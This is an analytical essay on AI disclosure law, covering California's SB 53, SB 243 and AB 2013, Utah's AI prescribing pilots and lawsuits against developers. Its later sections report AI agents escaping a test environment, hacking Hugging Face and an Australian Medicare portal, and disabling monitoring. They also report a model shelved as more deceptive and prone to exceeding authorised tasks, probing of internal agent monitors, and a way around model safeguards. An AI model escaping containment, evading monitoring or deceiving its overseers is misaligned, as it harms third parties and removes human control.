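Under SB 243, an operator without a suicide protocol can't let its chatbot talk to anyone, even if it discloses that it has none. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53. An earlier version of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent emotionally manipulative tactics for keeping users engaged, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). Legislators removed that duty before they passed the bill.

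The European Union's rule that chatbot users must know they are dealing with an AI took effect on August 2, 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of such a notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. The label probably failed to reduce the chatbot's influence because it told people nothing new, as at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

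A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Disclosing these instructions halved the chatbot's influence, at least in one short conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect might fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could misstate its chatbot's purpose.

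More informative notices don't always work, however. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered participants' trust in it and made them less inclined to use it again. But the warning didn't reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the conflict.

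The warned users felt just as understood and cared for, which may be why the advice still influenced them. People may find it easier to discount an argument about public policy than sympathy about their own lives. Neither experiment tested California's three-hour reminder to take a break.

### A teenager with a companion chatbot

A teenager who confides in a companion chatbot usually knows it's an AI. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who disclosed more to companion chatbots tended to have lower well-being, although unhappy people may also have more to confide. It recommended telling users explicitly that a chatbot isn't a person, but the experiments with labels suggest that this would do little by itself.

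It isn't clear how often companion chatbots create dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to use a companion chatbot with a group of about the same size assigned to play word games. After the study ended, 14 people kept using the chatbot and 40 kept playing the games. People who seek out a companion chatbot may become more attached than people who are assigned one, and a lonely 14-year-old may be at more risk than either.

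An AI notice also leaves out how the company designed the chatbot to behave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* describes an experiment on replies a chatbot might give when a user says goodbye, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" A teenager might want to know before signing up whether an app sends such replies, and so might a parent, who may never see the conversations.

SB 243 will produce some public data, but not enough to compare apps. Operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but the law doesn't let them add other figures, such as how many users they have. Suppose two apps each report 1,000 referrals. One may have ten times as many users as the other and miss most of those in danger. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis or that the app has got better at detecting them. The reminders also go only to users the operator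 knows are minors, so a teenager who lies about their age may not get them.

Specialists can judge this setting better than the teenager or the parents can. A researcher can open an account, pose as a teenager in distress and record the chatbot's replies, without the company's permission or its internal data. Such tests work well for finding dangerous answers but are less useful for measuring how a year of daily conversation affects someone, because that requires data on real users.

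### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. Adults with mild or moderate acne photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The AI scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and other topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

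Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. It set that rule aside for this one company and task, and doctors check the AI's work in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors review each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions directly and doctors review all of them afterwards, every week.
3. After that, doctors review at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

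To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out a prescription from the AI. The state must also approve the move, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

These are sensible tests, but small numbers limit what they can show. An AI that missed a hard stop for 1 patient in 100 would have about a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without a miss. In the last stage, a 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including any particular bad prescription. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch, which helps if those cases resembled those of real patients.

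Patients can judge part of the risk themselves. They can see whether their skin clears up and notice the most likely side effects, which are redness, dryness and peeling. They can't tell whether a good doctor would have chosen a different treatment, so the reviewing doctors have to judge that. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also gives patients some protection that doesn't depend on their judgement, because it bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm.

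The state publishes these agreements, including the benchmarks and the figures that each company must report. The monthly reports themselves go to the state. After a serious injury or system failure, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how much of this information reaches the public. A company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that doctors have already written. About three months in, the state posted an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. According to the update, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most where the AI and the doctors disagreed.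 The update didn't include the number of disagreements. An outside team had found possible weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit, but the state thought harm to typical users was unlikely.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot but removed two drugs from the pilot's list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot won approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee that pilot's prescription reviews. The board's specialists had some influence, but they also had the standing of an official body, which most outside critics of AI companies lack.

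Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, which would bring back the ordinary ban on unlicensed prescribing, so the state isn't relying on publicity to keep patients safe. Publishing the agreement lets outsiders check the state's judgement as well as the company's.

### A research agent inside its developer

Suppose a developer leaves an AI agent to improve its training code over a weekend. Only the developer's own staff use the agent, but if it plants a flaw that carries over into the next model, the people harmed may never have bought anything from the company. The public has no choice to make about this use of AI, so the conditions for an informed choice can't be met.

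Employees are best placed to judge the risk, but they work for the company and may be too busy to read everything the agent did. Outside specialists could judge it if they had access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. For a risk report that METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

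Without such access, outsiders can do little to check a company's account. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold them to what they wrote. That would deter a company only if it expected someone to find out the truth, and an outsider can't learn that an AI system worked unsupervised for a weekend by opening an account and testing the product. Under SB 53, a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to invite the evaluator back.

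## Whether publication has changed AI developers' conduct

California's two AI disclosure laws, SB 53 on safety and AB 2013 on training data, took effect in January 2026, so there is less than a year of evidence. The evidence is also weaker than it was for water suppliers or power plants. Nobody kept comparable figures on how safely developers worked before the laws, and the laws reached most large developers at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Researchers can measure what developers publish, but they learn about conduct mostly from incidents and the companies' own announcements.

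### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build and test their main models and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the index's first three years.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
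|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Company reports for seven, public documents for six |

Much of the change in scores comes from the scoring method. In 2024 companies could earn points by revealing new information in their reports, and on average they did so on about 17 of the 100 questions. In 2025 the researchers changed the questions, asking more about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 17-point fall in the average score therefore doesn't mean that a typical company's disclosure fell by that much.

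Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points, or half, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. IBM scored 95, so a high score is commercially possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The index gives comparable scores and identifies the company responsible for each. Both features seemed to help in other industries, but low scorers apparently face few consequences. All three editions predate the Californian laws, so they are most useful as a baseline.

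### What companies filed about their training data

AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative AI systems available to Californians. The summary must cover the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. An early version of the bill required "a description", but legislators weakened the wording after the industry objected.

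OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documents about their training data by January 2026, according to Shen and colleagues. OpenAI's short document lists public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which would describe almost any large developer. Google posted one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect anyone's data or copyright, or to change how companies train models.

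They attribute this kind of failure to three gaps. One is the specification gap, between a law's purpose and the facts it requires companies to disclose. Under California's AB 2013, an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok trained on one of their drawings may learn the source of a dataset and when xAI collected it, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. To get an answer, the illustrator would need to search the training data, and the law doesn't expressly require xAI to allow that.

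AB 2013 doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcing it, though California's Attorney General can probably sue under the state's general Unfair Competition Law for up to $2,500 per violation. A candid summary of its training data could cost a developer much more, because copyright holders could use it to decide whom to sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A court might find many violations in one bad filing, but a developer would still have good reason to keep its summary vague.

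Even an accurate and detailed filing might not change anything. Shen and colleagues call this the impact gap. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who dislikes the practice has few alternatives. Shen and colleagues would prefer that developers write disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits rather than for customers. These groups would still need more detail than current filings contain.

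### Whether a state can make a company speak

xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, is too vague, and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. Jones Walker (2026), a law firm, stresses that the judge didn't find the law constitutional, only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win.

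xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At a hearing on November 18, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court hadn't published a decision by November 28.

American courts usually let a state make companies disclose plain facts about what they sell. They are much stricter when the state makes a company express a view on a disputed question, which is why California lost the case over cancer warnings for acrylamide. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

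California says AB 2013 falls on the permitted side of this line. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument that the law requires facts that help consumers choose between AI models, which he calls "classic commercial speech". This defence is awkward because developers' disclosures so far contain little that would help anybody choose. More detailed disclosures would help consumers more, but would also strengthen xAI's complaint about trade secrets.

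Safety disclosures could be harder to defend than a list of datasets, because experts disagree about how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, and the answer is partly a matter of judgement. SB 53 lets each developer describe its approach in its own words, which should help, although the social media companies could also use their own words.

### What happens to a safety promise after publication

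SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change their promises and whether readers would notice.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across their twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment was any statement that the developer would do something, from "must" down to "may". Zhu recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how firm it was.

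Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about each material change. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, illustrated by a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. In the next version, DeepMind compared the pace with "historical rates" and gave no number. It announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so a reader might have expected a more precise threshold instead of a vaguer one.

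In eight of the twelve revisions the company published some account of what it had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, and Zhu calculated two rates for them:

- Under the lenient measure, a change is silent only if the account doesn't mention even the general topic. This was true of 118 changes, or 30%.
- The strict measure adds 134 changes for which the account named the topic but didn't make clear what had happened to the commitment. That brings the total to 252, or 64%.

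The other four revisions were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of them. Anyone can compare the old and new versions, so "silent" doesn't mean secret here. The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.

Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the framework. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of those count as strengthening the frameworks, just under half of all material changes weakened them. The 75% figure is therefore not enough to establish whether the frameworks have become weaker overall.

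Companies also seem less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the rates were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies usually mention the topic either way, but they are less likely to say that a commitment has become weaker than that it has become stronger.

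The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first pass and did the repeat runs that tested its reliability. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and the later checks moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. In a sample of 50, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which commitments had changed, but much less on how clearly the company had announced the changes. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. Different coders would probably change the numbers more than the overall picture. But all of these models come from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, so independent human coding would be a better test.

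There is no sign yet that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but these are too few revisions to show that anything got worse. The law requires developers to justify a material change, but not to list the promises they changed. Zhu proposes requiring them to list every material change and its direction. This would take very little work, since a developer presumably knows what it changed, and would save outsiders from comparing long documents line by line.

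### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of the seven revisions of its framework, but not for the largest, which replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in 2026. Of the 60 existing commitments that changed materially, 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. The commitments that Anthropic dropped included those to pause even if its competitors carried on. It explained this change at length.

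Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. A promise to pause resembles a ban that a company imposes on itself, so Anthropic moved from restriction toward disclosure, as California did when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. Outsiders can learn more from a Risk Report than from a promise, but the report doesn't commit Anthropic to stop if the findings are alarming.

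Competition is one likely reason for such changes. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, and DeepMind's lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Both companies made these changes before SB 53 took effect. The law may since have added another reason, because promising less is the simplest way to avoid a penalty. There is no direct evidence that this incentive influenced Anthropic.

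SB 53 has clearly affected what Anthropic writes. The company now has a separate compliance framework that follows the law's wording on revisions almost exactly and goes further by promising a changelog. Anthropic had published four versions of the framework by July 2026 but withdrew the first three, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that a high cybersecurity rating alone didn't require them.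 It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model.

In this case, publication worked partly as intended. A small group with no inside access compared two public documents, found an apparent contradiction and made OpenAI explain it. But OpenAI had written the promise, and it gave its own interpretation in the same report that announced the release. An ambiguous promise is hard to enforce, and only the Attorney General can bring an enforcement action under SB 53.

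A much more serious incident fell outside the law's reporting rules. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. Most of the law's reporting categories require actual harm, and a serious intrusion may not injure anyone.

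In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law that it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might partly want to hinder competitors and repair its reputation. Those motives wouldn't make the proposal bad, since it addresses the omission that the attack exposed.

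Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The state wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a $2,500 penalty per violation on each defendant. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

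Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other statutes make unlawful, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under it. The state also alleges that OpenAI's published assurances about safety were deceptive. A company that had published no assurances would be harder to sue for deception, but it could still face the nuisance claim.

### What OpenAI disclosed after the attack

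By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 is unlikely to have directly caused OpenAI to publish them, because even the incidents the law covers are reported confidentially to a state office.

The attack and the threat of legal action are better explanations. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep the attack secret. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI was also reviewing its models' past activity, and it deserves some credit for publishing cases that outsiders might never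 have discovered.

The published cases may be only a fraction of the total. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that investigators can learn more from a company than it chooses to publish. But Bonta's office says OpenAI left detailed questions unanswered (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

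Some of the evidence in California's complaint against OpenAI comes from the company's own publications. The complaint cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and a later research paper on the difficulty of supervising more capable models, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers could conclude that candour is dangerous, or that it is better to publish an incident than to have a victim or an investigator reveal it.

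One of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay shows the limits of voluntary disclosure, but a law like California's SB 53 might not have shortened it, because that law's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. The deadline is also useful to a foreign agency only if the incident meets the law's narrow definitions. If OpenAI took months to notice the breach, better monitoring would have helped more than a deadline.

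### A shelved model and a delayed training run

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

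This is the most likely case of SB 53 affecting a release. OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of the model's risks, and the release might have breached its framework. But the maximum penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and another incident would have been far more damaging when several states were already asking about the last one. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. Competition would normally push a company to release a model sooner, so some combination of these reasons must have outweighed that pressure.

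On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. SB 53 doesn't regulate when a developer may start training, and Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so the most likely explanation is Anthropic's own judgement. The company may also have wanted to influence competitors and lawmakers, since Amodei announced the delay in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

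The delay shows that a developer can slow down without a law or a binding promise, but the effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

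## Whether disclosure is enough when the harm is severe and falls on others

Anthropic chose to delay its training run, but a developer that judged the risk differently could have gone ahead. Some firms will continue a risky practice under any disclosure rule, so leaving the practice legal makes sense only if the harm they do is tolerable. This is the fifth premise, and it is least likely to hold when the harm is severe and falls on strangers.

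Someone who buys a motorbike after reading the accident figures has mostly accepted a risk to themselves. A company that reads a system card and buys access to a model that could help someone make a pathogen can't accept that risk for the people who would catch the disease. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar contrast between seat belts and AI, because people can reduce their own risk in a car by buckling up but can't opt out of the effects of widely used AI on society.

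Disclosure can work even when the harm falls on third parties. The fracking rules seem to have made rivers cleaner for people who had bought nothing from the drillers. But a campaign group can measure the salt in a river, complain, and check whether the level falls. Rare disasters don't allow this kind of repeated measurement. Until one happens, a reckless firm's record can look the same as a careful one's, and afterwards public anger comes too late for the victims.

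### A firm that publishes the risk and carries on

Suppose a practice saves a firm $50 million (*g*) but carries a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to other people. Publishing the practice costs the firm $10 million in lost sales (*L*), so the firm publishes, carries on and comes out $40 million ahead. The expected harm is $1 billion, 20 times what the practice saves, even though nobody has lied or misunderstood anything.

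Lost sales depend on how customers feel about the practice, which may have little to do with the size of the risk to strangers. If the possible harm doubled to $2 trillion, *L* could easily stay at $10 million.

To stop the firm, something has to cost it another $40 million.

| Added to publication | What would stop the firm |
|---|---|
| More publicity | Lost sales of more than $50 million, five times the original figure |
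| Liability after a disaster | An expected payout of more than $40 billion if the disaster happens |
| A fine the firm is certain to pay | More than $40 million |
| A fine the firm has a one-in-four chance of paying | More than $160 million |

Liability deters a firm only if the firm could pay for the harm. Suppose a practice saves a firm $50 million, has $10 million in other costs, and carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster whose damages would exceed the firm's assets. A firm with $20 billion of assets would carry on, because a 0.1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of only $20 million. A firm with $100 billion would stop, unless it thought the victims had less than a 40% chance of winning in court. If the practice saved $500 million, a firm would stop only if it expected to pay more than $490 billion after a disaster.

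Compulsory insurance is a common remedy when firms can't pay for the harm they might do, but it may not work for the most severe harms. According to a lawsuit described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told the SEC in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

A fine can be much smaller than a payout because regulators can impose it before a disaster happens. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small in this example, and a developer whose framework allowed the practice might not be in violation. Europe's maximum, about $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, would be enough if the company thought it had more than about a 13% chance of paying it. But a legislature that fines a firm for the practice itself, and not just for hiding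 it, has stopped relying on disclosure and banned the practice.

Whether a ban is a good idea depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody can measure well. Suppose a practice saves $50 million but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. At a 1-in-20,000 chance of disaster, the expected harm equals the saving, and at lower odds a ban would cost more than it saved. Experience won't quickly show whether a practice is above or below that threshold. If ten firms each ran a 0.1% risk every year for ten years, there would be nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster, but about a 90% chance that nothing happened and the disclosure rule looked like a success.

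These sums also assume that money could compensate for the harm. If the harm is mass deaths, no payment can do that, which is a further reason to prefer rules that apply before any harm occurs.

### Describing precautions without proving that they work

*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay from Stanford Law School, objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that the precautions prevent catastrophes. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or prescribe any tests. It also doesn't forbid developers to release models that fail their own tests, though a developer's framework might. According to the essay, such a law wouldn't have prevented Chernobyl but would have created an appearance of oversight.

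The essay is less convincing about disclosure in general. It notes that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels haven't solved obesity, but few laws of any kind would meet that standard. Direct regulation of banks didn't prevent the crash either. The essay also gives SB 1047 too much credit by describing it as a ban on models that failed defined safety tests. The bill left the courts to decide which risks were unreasonable.

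In a November 2025 brief, Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step but inadequate as a federal law. Under SB 53, a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. If it discovered that a model already in use posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the law itself wouldn't require it to reduce that risk. Nobody systematically checks compliance either, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The brief quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

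Part of this criticism is that Congress can take years to update an outdated law, even when people agree that it needs to change, while state legislators can amend one fairly quickly. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers the law covers and what they must report. Illinois's audits should fill some of the gap in verification from 2028.

The objection that disclosure sets no minimum standard is harder to answer. The firm in the worked example could continue a practice with an expected harm of $1 billion and still comply, as long as it described the practice accurately.

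### Why a government might still start with disclosure

A ban has to define what it forbids, and supporters of SB 53 doubt that regulators can write a good definition yet. When Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025, there were no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. Some experts thought AI-enabled attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months. Models could often detect that they were being tested, so a dangerous model might behave well in a test. A law banning models that fail a particular test could therefore block useful models and allow dangerous ones.

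A bad rule can also outlast the reasons for it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a premature response could entrench ineffective policies, and SB 1047 is an example of how quickly a rule can become outdated. The bill would have covered models according to the scale of their training. Within months of its veto, developers were getting much of their progress from using more computing power while a model runs, and models needed less training to reach a given level of performance.

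SB 53 kept the same computing threshold, so it has the same flaw, but the flaw matters less in a disclosure rule. If the threshold is wrong, some reports will be missing or unnecessary, whereas under a ban a wrong threshold would determine which models people could use.

Disclosure can produce the evidence for a better rule, which the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) calls "evidence-seeking policy". If several developers have to publish how they test for weapons risks, a regulator can see which methods find problems and make the best ones compulsory. Published figures on toxic emissions offer some support for this argument, because they probably helped states write stricter rules. CDT adds that a developer will be more reluctant to skip an important test if it has to admit this publicly.

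On this view, SB 53 was never meant to be enough by itself. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say it shouldn't be the last step in how the United States governs advanced AI, and Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency alone is insufficient.

These are good reasons to start with disclosure, but they depend on the evidence arriving, and legislators acting on it, before a disaster happens. With cigarettes, Congress used a weak warning to hold off stronger ones. The evidence also has to be good enough to use. CDT thinks a summary rating a model's risk as "low" or "medium" has limited value unless outside experts get enough detail to repeat the tests. SB 53 requires only summaries.

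The argument about entrenchment supports early action as much as delay. Bommasani and colleagues' main example of a lasting early mistake is doing too little when the internet was new. Its first designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other, although researchers were documenting computer crime by the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and reached 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained as the internet grew, and became much harder to fix.

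Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. This makes it harder to argue that regulators don't know what to forbid, at least for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the first real case could be a pandemic, so regulators would have to act on tests and forecasts.

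### The order that took two models off the market

On June 2, 2026, the White House released an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The licence requirement applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

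The trigger was reportedly a private warning from another American company, not anything Anthropic had published. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which could let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it had reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, developers could hardly release anything new.

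On June 26 the department let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by July 1, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The order worked much faster than a disclosure rule could have. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day, whereas pressure from customers and journalists might have taken months to work. But the government announced neither the order nor its reasons at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had prevented a serious attack or needlessly removed a useful product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that one-off private directives leave the public uninformed about the threat.

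A senior official told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order also rested on a new legal basis. The department had long held that using software remotely didn't count as an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The government has since moved further from such a process. In August it reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for frontier models but didn't publish it, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is not voluntary in practice. Secrecy makes both government restrictions and companies' safety practices harder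 to judge.

### A lawsuit that cites the companies' own warnings

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court, seeking a much broader restriction. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI want an immediate order that stops these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. The order would also bar AI systems from running research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

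The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that their complaint cites warnings by Amodei and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, about the destruction of civilisation. The complaint also cites Anthropic's filing about insurance. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and the nonprofits are trying to use one of those disclosures as grounds for stopping the company. If they succeed, the disclosure will have led to a restriction without customers having to react to the disclosure themselves.

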